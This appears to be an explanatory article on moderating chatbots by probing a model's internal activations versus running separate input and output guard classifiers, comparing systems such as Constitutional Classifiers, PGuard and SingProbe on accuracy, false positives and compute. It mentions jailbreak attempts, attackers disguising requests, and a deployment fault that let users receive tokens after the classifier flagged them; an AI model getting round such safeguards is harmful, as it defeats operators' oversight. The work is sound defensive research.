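# Moderating a chatbot by reading its internal states, alongside or instead of input and output classifiers

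## Where moderation sits in a deployed chatbot

Moderating a chatbot means screening what users ask it and what it answers, so that the operator can stop exchanges that break its rules, such as requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers do part of this by training the large language model that writes the answers to decline harmful requests. Operators also run classifiers, programs that score a conversation for harm. These usually work on text alone, with one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. Since 2025, developers have been adding classifiers that instead take as input the numbers the chatbot's model computes internally while it works. Google DeepMind runs such classifiers in its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and OpenAI added them to two of the three models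 described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It is still unclear whether these newer classifiers can replace the text classifiers or should only supplement them. The answer depends mostly on how much each kind costs to run and which harmful exchanges it misses.

### One message and three reading points

Suppose a user types, "Which household cleaners should I never mix?" The operator's software splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the protected model, the one whose conversations the operator wants to moderate. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes one vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for every token and replaces it with a new vector that also draws on the earlier tokens. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a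 probability for every possible next token, then picks one. It adds that token to the text, runs it through the layers, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Most services show the user the words as the model produces them.

An operator can attach a classifier to this process at the prompt, at the activations or at the answer.

The usual tool for checking prompts is an external classifier, often called a "guard model", which is a separate model that reads and judges the text of the conversation. It needs nothing from the protected model, so the two can run at the same time. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, notes that a small classifier need not delay the first word of the answer. However, at this stage there is no answer to judge, and a careful parent and someone who wants to make a toxic gas could ask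 the question about cleaners in the same words.

An external output classifier checks the text that the user is about to receive. The operator can hold the answer back until the classifier has scored all of it, or score it while the model is still writing (streaming). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text monitor can inspect output before it is delivered, or before an AI agent runs a command, but that frequent checks add cost and delay.

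An internal classifier takes the protected model's activations as input. The model computes activations for every token of the prompt before it starts answering, and then for every token of the answer, so a single internal classifier can cover both, though not all do. Kramár and colleagues score only prompts, whereas Alfano and colleagues' classifier scores each token of an agent's session, including the user's requests, the model's reasoning and its tool calls.

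Most internal classifiers are probes, small classifiers that developers train on a model's activations. The simplest is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ the squeezing function. The protected model already computes h to answer, so the only extra work is the multiplication and the sum.

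The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any conversation that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful ones it misses. A classifier with a false-negative rate of 10% has a detection rate, or recall, of 90%. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

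### Trained refusals and wrapper refusals

If the person asking about cleaners gets a refusal, it can come from the protected model or from the software around it, called the wrapper. In a trained refusal, the model writes the refusal because it was trained to decline requests of that sort. In a wrapper refusal, the wrapper stops the exchange because of a classifier's score, regardless of what the model would have written.

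Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models can see this difference. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. When a streaming classifier intervenes, the response ends with a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber", and part of an answer may already have been sent. The server reports the request as successful, so a developer who checks only for errors will miss the intervention. The developer also has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or the conversation will keep producing refusals.

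Operators want wrapper refusals because users can defeat trained ones with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. Kramár and colleagues consider current training methods too weak against jailbreaks to be enough on their own. In an early 2025 Anthropic test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that relied only on its training blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts. Training has improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of attempts on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used different attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but even the highest rate leaves about one attempt in twelve unrefused, and an attacker can try again. OpenAI therefore uses both trained refusals and classifiers around the model.

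The wrapper can also fail. During Anthropic's tests, one participant appeared to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question, but the researchers traced it to a fault in their deployment that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the text.

### From Llama Guard to Constitutional Classifiers

Developers who wanted to screen a chatbot in 2023 could reuse tools made for moderating online comments, such as Google's Perspective or OpenAI's moderation service. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, found that these tools suited chatbots poorly because they enforced fixed policies that customers could not change, relied on small models, and did not distinguish the user's messages from the assistant's. Users mostly ask for information and help, and assistants supply it, so judging a user's message is a different task from judging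 an assistant's reply.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was an early model built to classify both user prompts and chatbot responses. Meta started with the smallest Llama 2 model, which has seven billion parameters, and trained it on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses. Its in-house testers had labelled these under six categories of harm plus "safe". The same model handles both tasks, and only the wording of its instructions changes, depending on whether it is assessing the user or the agent. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent replies that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. The answer falls under criminal planning, although the question is harmless. The model's output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to that first word serves as the score. Because the categories are part of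 the instructions, an operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the first generation of Anthropic's system of that name, which also treats prompt and answer separately, but with a dedicated classifier for each. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that set out permitted and restricted content. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated training examples from these rules, and the researchers disguised many of the examples with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. The answer classifier runs as the answer is generated. At every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the wrapper halts the answer once that estimate passes the threshold. Because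 a halt is final, the researchers scored each position in the later part of training by the highest estimate reached so far, to match how the classifier is used.

The prototype that outside testers attacked was far too strict for a product because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues widened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the share of successful jailbreaks in automated tests fell from 86% to 4.4%. But refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

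The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the system's rules covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same methods to their earlier rules, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. Narrowing the scope was one way to manage false positives. When Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they targeted only biological weapons, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called some false positives inevitable.

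These costs led researchers to look for cheaper methods. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues observed that using Haiku to filter Sonnet raises the cost of running the chatbot by roughly a quarter, and asked whether computations that the protected model already performs could do the filtering instead. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that the compute cost and refusal rate of their earlier system at Anthropic "limited the deployment viability". They also redesigned it for security, because attackers had found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless when read alone. Anthropic puts the added compute of the successor, which combines a probe with an external classifier, at roughly 1%.

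### Rare harm and false flags

A rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals looks large next to the rate of harmful exchanges. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model rewrite the final answer in past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. That estimate covers bad answers in a single category, and OpenAI warns that its labels can be imprecise for rare behaviour, so the figure gives only an order of magnitude.

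Take a round number near it: one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with a detection rate of 90% flags 90 of the 100. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. The operator ends up with about 1,090 flags, of which 90, or roughly 8%, are right. In general, with a share b of harmful exchanges, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the share of flags that are right (the classifier's precision) is

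precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

When b is tiny, f dominates the result. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags (approx.) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching every harmful exchange would help much less. If a classifier caught all 100 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

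This is why results at very low false-positive rates matter most and some common measures of accuracy can mislead. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore adopted a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the low end. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, depends on what share of the test set is harmful. With the same error rates, the classifier in the example would have an F1 of about 0.95 on a test set that is half harmful and about 0.15 on the million exchanges.

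False-positive rates also depend on which harmless conversations the researchers chose. Many test sets are full of hard negatives, harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flags at most 5% of a deliberately challenging set of harmless sessions. A 5% rate would produce about 50,000 false flags per million ordinary exchanges. The true rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower, because most of it is everyday requests such as recipes and spreadsheet help, but it can't be measured with hard negatives.

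The harm from a false flag depends on how the wrapper responds to it. If the wrapper refuses every flagged exchange, the classifier in the example blocks about eleven harmless exchanges for each harmful one. If the wrapper only sends flagged exchanges to a second, more accurate classifier, the same thousand false flags take some extra computing time and most users never notice them.

Some argue that a good enough internal classifier makes separate classifiers unnecessary. Recent support comes from Alfano and colleagues, whose probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor detected 72.7%. Others argue for keeping separate classifiers because a full language model reading the text copes better than a probe with kinds of input missing from its training data, which they consider worth the extra compute. A third group favors combining the two in a cascade, where a probe screens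 every exchange with very little extra compute and a stronger external classifier examines the few it flags.

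## How a classifier reads a model's internal states

Developers set a linear probe's weights using conversations labelled harmful or harmless, and the choice of conversations affects what the probe can detect. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The prompts came from an early version of the machine-written, partly disguised training data for the original Constitutional Classifiers. Kramár and colleagues, who wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, used attacks and hard negatives that security specialists had selected and labelled. They added random chat and coding traffic because a deployed probe mostly scores such traffic.

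The developers then run the protected model on each conversation and record its activations, without changing the model. They have to choose which layers to record. Kramár and colleagues used one from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the vectors from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Anthropic's models, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe that used every layer, and probes on fewer layers let more through. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), about a family of probes that Ant Group trained for 29 open models, found little gain beyond three layers. Even going from the final layer alone to three raised AUROC for harmful answers only from 0.965 to 0.968. The results may differ because extra layers help more against attackers like those in Anthropic's test, who worked hard to disguise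 what they wanted, than on the standard benchmarks Ant Group used.

Fitting the probe means finding weights that give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores. For token t, a linear probe computes

z_t = w · h_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here z_t is the raw score and p_t is the squeezed one. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −4 becomes about 0.02. Training adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it is much larger for a confident mistake than for a narrow one.

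Developers choose the threshold using examples the probe wasn't trained on, since a probe usually does better on its training examples than on new ones. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error, counting a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false flag on a hard negative. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an internal classifier from Alibaba, uses a separate threshold for each of 29 categories of harm, with different values for prompts and answers.

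Many probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, so their results depend on the random numbers that training starts from. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the data used to set the threshold. This usually reduced the final test error by about 0.3 percentage points. Changing the design helped much more. A typical run of the simplest linear probe had a weighted error of 6.4%, compared with 2.5% for a typical run of the best design. Those designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores of many tokens.

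### From token scores to a verdict

A prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 10,000 raw scores, which the wrapper must reduce to one number to compare with the threshold. The mean, the obvious choice, can hide a short harmful passage. If 50 of the tokens belong to a harmful request and score 6, while the other 9,950 score −4, the mean is −3.95, almost the same as it would be without the harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues' mean probe missed 99% of the attacks they had placed in very long prompts full of computer code.

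An exponential moving average gives the most recent tokens most of the weight:

m_t = α z_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1)

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5 and took the highest value the average reached in the prompt. They averaged the squeezed scores, while the example here averages the raw ones, as Kramár and colleagues did. In the example, the average climbs from −4 to 4.75 within three tokens of the start of the harmful passage, and later tokens can't lower the maximum. The method needs no extra training, because the researchers fitted the weights with the plain mean and changed only how they combined the scores afterwards.

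Another method tested, the "suffix probe", adds to the end of the prompt a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information, and uses only the activations at the last token. Answering the question requires the model to gather the relevant information at that position. The suffix probe performed about as well as the moving average, but the protected model had to process the extra words.

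An attention probe learns how much each token should count. A small neural network turns each activation vector into a new vector y_t, and two learned vectors, q and v, supply the token's weight and its score:

score = Σ exp(q · y_t) (v · y_t) / Σ exp(q · y_t)

The probe can have several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their results. It can update both sums as each token arrives, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text.

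The weights within a head always add up to one, though, so the ordinary tokens in a long enough prompt can still outweigh a short harmful passage. If each of the 50 harmful tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, they together have 43% of the weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens but less than 1% in one of 900,000, about the length of the long harmless prompts in Google's tests.

Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to avoid this. Each head takes the highest value of v · y_t at any token, and the probe adds up these maxima:

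score = Σ over heads of max over t of (v · y_t)

When a classifier uses the maximum of its token scores, harmless text cannot dilute a high score, but a harmless token can score above the threshold by chance. If one harmless token in a million did so, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of being falsely flagged.

For further tests, Google's researchers selected a rolling-window probe, which takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. One odd token has less influence than in MultiMax, but a harmful passage of only ten tokens can still fill a window. The researchers trained this probe only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also gave good results, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens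 did not fit in the processors' memory.

The researchers also gave the task of designing a probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, and arrived at variants of MultiMax without any hint. Its best design performed at a level statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling-window probe.

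Combining scores also affects how steady they are. *PGuard* compares a version that scores each token on its own with versions that carry information forward, either in moving averages of several lengths or in a small recurrent network. When the moving-average version flagged a text, its score stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row about 93% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for the version that scores each token on its own.

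### One label for a whole exchange

A classifier that works while the model is still writing must give a sensible score at every token, but training labels usually apply to the whole exchange. Two answers about household cleaners might open with the same paragraph on ventilation, after which one lists mixtures to avoid and the other explains how to make a toxic gas. The opening is harmless in both, yet it is labeled "harmless" in one exchange and "harmful" in the other. If every token counts equally in training, the classifier learns to give the shared opening a score near 0.5.

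Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They replaced the raw score at each position with the average over the latest 16 tokens, so that an isolated spike could not turn a whole exchange into a harmful one. They also weighted the loss at each position according to its smoothed score, written s_t here:

weight_t = exp(s_t / τ) / Σ exp(s_k / τ), summed over all positions k

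loss = Σ weight_t × (cross-entropy loss at t)

This weighting is called a softmax. The temperature τ controls how much more weight high scores get. When τ is near zero, only the highest score counts, and when it is very large, all positions count equally. Anthropic used a temperature of 1.

The table works through an exchange with four positions, whose smoothed scores are −4, −3, 2 and 3.

| Smoothed score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
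|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.268 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Plain mean | | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Softmax-weighted | | 0.08 | 2.79 |

If the exchange is harmful, the plain mean loss is 1.81, nearly all of it from the first two positions. Training would push up the scores there, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. Softmax weighting lowers the loss to 0.08 because it gives those positions very little weight. If the exchange is harmless, the same weights emphasize the two false alarms, and the loss rises from 1.31 to 2.79. This asymmetry suits streaming, where a single flag is enough to halt an answer.

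In Anthropic's tests, each change alone reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most. Averaging over many more or many fewer than 16 tokens worked less well. The combination also worked better than the running-maximum method used to train the original Constitutional Classifiers. For live use, the researchers switched to an exponential moving average because it stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

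The *SingProbe Technical Report* identifies a weakness in the softmax weighting. Scores are unreliable early in training, so a harmless token that happens to score high can receive most of the weight and make the errors worse. Ant Group starts with nearly equal weights and strengthens the softmax as the scores spread out. Ant Group compared the methods using the same data, protected model and probe design. For individual tokens, equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.923, while Anthropic's loss (in Ant Group's reproduction) and Ant Group's version both gave 0.948, so weighting by score accounts for nearly all of the improvement in locating harm. The gentler start made more difference when the probe judged complete answers, with an average F1 of 0.873 against 0.865 for Anthropic's loss.

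Developers can also use more detailed labels. Alibaba labelled segments within each conversation and trained PGuard on positions near the end of each segment. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate classifier that scores text as it arrives, Alibaba generated several continuations of each partial answer and measured risk by the share that turned harmful. The SingProbe report describes this approach as expensive because it requires generating and judging many continuations for every partial answer.

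A classifier that reacts only to the question could also do well in tests of streaming classifiers, because harmful answers in public datasets usually turn harmful almost at once, as the SingProbe report observes. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the harmful answers it detected triggered a flag within the first tenth of the text, but such early flags don't necessarily show that a classifier is responding to the answer. Ant Group therefore built a test set that includes safe refusals of harmful questions and answers with long harmless openings before the harmful part.

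Even so, a high score on a harmless opening is not always a mistake. Ant Group took 500 questions with harmless partial answers, recorded SingProbe's score at the last token, and had the protected model continue each answer eight times. A separate classifier judged the continuations. About 2% turned harmful where the score had been lowest, compared with 43% where it had been highest. The activations evidently contain some information about whether an answer will turn harmful, which a text classifier would have to infer from the words so far.

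### Retraining the last layer

A linear probe scores each token separately, so it relies on the protected model to relate the tokens to one another. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested a more powerful internal classifier, a retrained copy of the model's last layer. The copy takes its input from the layers below, which the protected model runs anyway. The researchers appended a question about harm to the prompt and trained the copy to answer "harmful" or "not". The original last layer still produced the chatbot's answers, so the training could not alter them.

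They compared this classifier and their probes with separate classifiers of several sizes, all based on Claude 3 models. The table lists them roughly from most to least accurate on a test set of bioweapons requests and harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Added compute, as a share of the protected model's |
|---|---|
| Separate model, as large as the protected model | 100% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) |
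| Separate model, large | 25% |
| Separate model, medium | 9% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Suffix probe | 3% |
| Separate model, small | 2% |
| Separate model, extra small | 0.6% |
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) |

The retrained layer performed about as well as the large separate model, and the moving-average probe about as well as the suffix probe. Anthropic doesn't publish the dimensions of its models, so three of the compute figures are illustrative rather than measured. Even allowing for a large error in those figures, one extra layer takes much less compute than a separate model a quarter of the protected model's size.

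Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The researchers think the retrained layer benefits from the larger model underneath it. On held-out examples of the same kind as its training data, the retrained layer fitted the labels less well than separate classifiers that matched it on the main test, but it handled unfamiliar disguises better. The experiment covered only prompts, and those from human attackers had been written to defeat other safeguards. An attacker who targeted the retrained layer directly might do better.

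### Compute and delay

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. They assume the model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each vector, and count one multiplication and one addition for each number, which gives 2 × 46 × 4,096. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. The dimensions they assume may be too small for that model, but even if the probe needed twice as many operations, the separate classifier would need over 10,000 times as many as the probe. At 377,000 operations per token, the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the work of a model with 27 billion parameters.

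Measured delays are much longer than that, but still small. Ant Group ran SingProbe on its Ling-3.0-flash model with prompts of 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 tokens and up to 32 simultaneous requests. The time between tokens rose by less than 0.5%. Scoring the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by around 1% to 2%, although at some loads the random variation was larger than the effect. On three models of 9 to 122 billion parameters, PGuard increased the time to the first token by at most 3.6% and the time per later token by at most 3.1%. Both systems use more elaborate probes than the linear one in Anthropic's estimate, which explains part of the difference. For comparison, Alibaba found that adding a large separate guard model could raise the total serving cost to 2.7 times that of the protected model alone. The ratio would be lower for a larger protected model, because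 the guard's cost would stay the same.

Most of the remaining delay comes from the software that runs the model. The main processor queues operations for the graphics processor (GPU) ahead of time. If the main processor has to wait for a harm score before queuing more, the GPU is idle and every conversation it is handling is delayed. Starting an operation also takes time, however small the operation, and a probe consists of many small operations.

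Alibaba's engineers sped up PGuard partly by removing such waits. With its recurrent version, the three models initially produced about 3% to 5% fewer tokens per second. Several smaller improvements brought the loss to 2.9–4.1%. Copying the scores to the main processor in the background then cut it to 1.2–1.8%, without changing the probe's calculations. The engineers also merged the final steps of nine small classifiers, replacing 18 matrix multiplications with two, and computed scores only every few tokens.

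Getting the right activations to the right probe is also difficult because serving software such as vLLM processes many users' conversations in one pass, with their tokens stacked as rows in a single table. One pass might contain three rows from one user's prompt and one row for the 58th token of another user's conversation, and the next might be arranged differently. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that reads vLLM's schedule before each pass and works out the conversation and position for every row. Matching a row to the wrong conversation could stop one user's answer because of another user's request. Some models in vLLM also return a layer's activations in two parts, which the library has to add together. A probe that received only one part would still produce scores, but meaningless ones.

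The operator must also decide whether the model should wait for the probe. In Khatri's library, an inline probe finishes before the model produces the next token and can stop the answer, while an asynchronous probe takes activations from a queue and returns each result when it finishes. Khatri tested a deliberately slow asynchronous probe that took a tenth of a second per token. The model produced tokens at about half its normal speed when it had to wait for space in the queue. When the library dropped activations instead, the model kept its normal speed, but the probe missed about half of the tokens.

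On vLLM, pausing one conversation can delay all the others in the same pass. A request to stop takes effect only at the next pass, so the model produces at least one more token. Khatri's speed tests ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop and included no GPU measurements. The overhead was too small to distinguish from random variation, but GPUs produce tokens much faster, so the same probe would take up a larger share of each step.

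An operator can avoid most of this engineering by running an external classifier as a separate service. But a classifier that checks answers has to process each new piece of text after the protected model produces it. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, this adds a delay of at least one full pass through the classifier.

### When the protected model changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. The hundredth number in another model's activation vector generally represents something different, and further training can shift the same model's activations. *PGuard* requires choosing layers and training again for each model it protects, even within the same family, and Alibaba sets new thresholds each time. Ant Group trained a separate SingProbe for each of its 29 models. An external classifier can keep running when the chatbot's model changes, although the new model may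 produce kinds of answers missing from the classifier's training data.

Fitting a probe takes little computation. Khatri trained a linear probe on 2,000 online comments in about four minutes on a laptop, and nearly all of that time was spent running GPT-2 to collect activations. Storing and reloading a large model's activations can take longer than recomputing them, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recomputed them during training and fitted several probe designs in the same pass. Using more than about a quarter of their labelled exchanges did not improve the probe. A developer who updates the protected model can reuse the labelled conversations, but has to run the new model on them, refit the probe, set the threshold again and repeat the safety tests before release.

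## The case for replacing separate classifiers

An operator who could rely on a probe alone would have one less large model to run, though refitting the probe for every new model takes work. To judge a question about household cleaners, a guard model runs the text through dozens of its own layers to work out what the user is asking for, and the protected model has to do the same to answer. *PGuard* presents internal classification as a way to avoid much of this duplicate computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) points out that most requests are harmless, so a separate language model that checks every one of them uses a very large amount of computation at minimum.

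Replacing a separate classifier with an internal one could also improve the quality of moderation. Operators usually choose a guard model smaller than the chatbot to save money, so the weaker model classifies the conversation. If a stronger model's activations separate harmful from harmless conversations better, an internal classifier should improve whenever the operator upgrades the chatbot. So far the benefit of a bigger model looks real but small. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, moving Ant Group's probe from the small Ling-3.0-tiny to the larger Ling-3.0-flash raised average F1 from 0.856 to 0.867 on prompts and from 0.851 to 0.873 on answers. Alibaba's results are less clear. With the recurrent version of PGuard, going from a model of 9 billion parameters to one of 122 billion raised F1 on prompts from 0.836 to 0.851 but lowered it on answers from 0.860 to 0.857.

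A sceptic might reply that a probe is too simple for difficult conversations and that these, at least, need a second model. Oldfield and colleagues instead spend more computation on the same activations. Their classifier starts as a linear probe and adds terms of increasing order:

score = w₀ + w · z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_(k,r) (u_(k,r) · z)^k, for k = 2 up to n

Here z is the prompt's average activation vector, and w₀, w, λ and u are learned. The second-order terms capture interactions between pairs of numbers in the vector, the third-order terms capture interactions among triples, and so on. The classifier stops adding terms once the squeezed score is close enough to 0 or 1. On prompts from the WildGuardMix safety dataset, Oldfield and colleagues matched the full classifier's performance while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. For some kinds of harm, the extra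 terms improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10%. These comparisons are with other probes, so a guard model might still do better on the hard cases.

### Tests against guard models

Ant Group and Alibaba each compared their internal classifiers with open guard models on public benchmarks. The table gives the average F1 of the internal classifier and of the best open guard model in each comparison.

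| Test | Internal classifier | Best open guard model |
|---|---|---|
| SingProbe, prompts (6 benchmarks) | 0.867 | 0.871 (YuFeng-XGuard-8B) |
| SingProbe, answers (8 benchmarks) | 0.873 | 0.860 (Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B) |
| PGuard, prompts (6 benchmarks) | 0.836 | 0.834 (Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B) |
| PGuard, answers (8 benchmarks) | 0.860 | 0.881 (YuFeng-XGuard-8B) |

The two companies used different mixes of benchmarks, so SingProbe and PGuard scores aren't directly comparable. Within each row, the gap is about two points or less. Ant Group also used GPT-5.1, a general model from OpenAI, as a judge. It scored 0.868 on prompts but only 0.780 on answers.

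The fairest comparison in *PGuard* is with classifiers built on the same base model. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B were both made from Qwen3-8B, and Alibaba also fitted PGuard to an unmodified Qwen3-8B. The moving-average version of PGuard scored 0.827 on prompts and 0.858 on answers, compared with 0.814 and 0.866 for Qwen3Guard-Gen and 0.834 and 0.830 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. A small add-on to a model already running therefore did about as well as a guard built from a full copy of that model.

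PGuard was also much cheaper than running a second large model. In Alibaba's tests, it raised the cost of serving a chatbot to 1.036 times the original, while a second model can raise it to 2.7 times. The recurrent version on Qwen3.5-9B averaged an F1 of 0.848 across prompts and answers, against 0.840 for Qwen3Guard-Gen. YuFeng-XGuard, which the cost comparison leaves out, would average 0.857 on the same benchmarks, so an operator who chose it over PGuard would pay for an extra model to gain about one point of F1.

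PGuard's lead was larger on prompts with images. A model that accepts images turns them into vectors in the same sequence as the words, so PGuard can score both together. On eight sets of these prompts, PGuard averaged 0.741, compared with 0.474 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. Some of that lead comes from PGuard having trained on similar data, because most of its image training data came from the training portion of one of the eight sets. But PGuard also scored 0.798 against 0.426 on BeaverTails-V, which was not in that training data. On text prompts about cyberattacks and weapons, the best version of PGuard scored 0.833 and the best guard model scored 0.755.

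*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by university researchers, reported a clearer advantage for internal representations. It introduced SIREN, a classifier that fits a linear probe to every layer, keeps the numbers in each activation vector that matter most to the probe, and passes them to a small neural network. The researchers trained SIREN on each of the four base models behind Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, then compared it with the guard model made from the same base on seven benchmarks. SIREN had the higher macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless examples) on all four base models, including 0.867 to 0.834 on Qwen3-4B and 0.863 to 0.770 on Llama 3.1 8B.

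Single-layer probes scored highest in the middle layers, at around 0.79. Much of SIREN's advantage therefore came from combining layers. Training SIREN on Qwen3-4B took six hours on one GPU.

### How well the scores hold up

SIREN's win over the guard models is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks they tested it on, while the guard models came with their own policies. Definitions of harmful content differ between benchmarks, and a classifier trained on examples from each benchmark can learn its standard. The largest gap between SIREN and Qwen3Guard was on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where SIREN on Qwen3-4B scored 0.912 and the guard model scored 0.783.

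Alibaba later tested SIREN on Llama 3.1 8B against PGuard and other systems. SIREN averaged 0.741 on prompts and 0.737 on answers, below every external guard model in the comparison, though it had the best score of any system on OpenAI's dataset. On S-Eval, a benchmark outside its training data, it scored 0.558 for prompts and 0.365 for answers. Unfamiliar data can't fully explain the weak results, since SIREN also did badly on answers from WildGuardMix, which was in its training mix, and the two teams calculated F1 differently. Jiao and colleagues had found that SIREN beat guard models on one benchmark it had not seen, a set of reasoning traces from other models, but Alibaba's wider test shows that this advantage doesn't reliably carry over to other benchmarks.

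SIREN's tests also don't show whether the protected model's own activations are especially useful, because the base model processed text that people or other models had written. An operator could deploy SIREN the same way, as an external classifier built on a separate copy of Qwen3-4B. The operator would still have to run a second model, but the researchers estimate that it would need about a quarter as much computation as a guard model of the same size, because it processes the text in a single pass and doesn't write out a verdict.

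The same objection applies to most of the results above. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticised developers of streaming probes for testing them on fixed transcripts from older models or human writers, rather than on text generated by the model being protected. For their own internal classifier, also called Kelp, they had ten open models answer prompts from four safety datasets, and labelled about 268,000 exchanges with the help of another language model. Each classifier therefore judged answers written by the model it was protecting.

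The large guard models did poorly under these conditions. The table shows their F1 scores on the two text datasets, where Qwen3-8B is the protected model and an answer counts as flagged if any of its tokens is flagged.

| Classifier | WildGuard prompts | S-Eval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp (internal) | 0.833 | 0.925 |
| RoBERTa (external, 125 million parameters) | 0.766 | 0.876 |
| ShieldGemma (external, 9 billion) | 0.635 | 0.655 |
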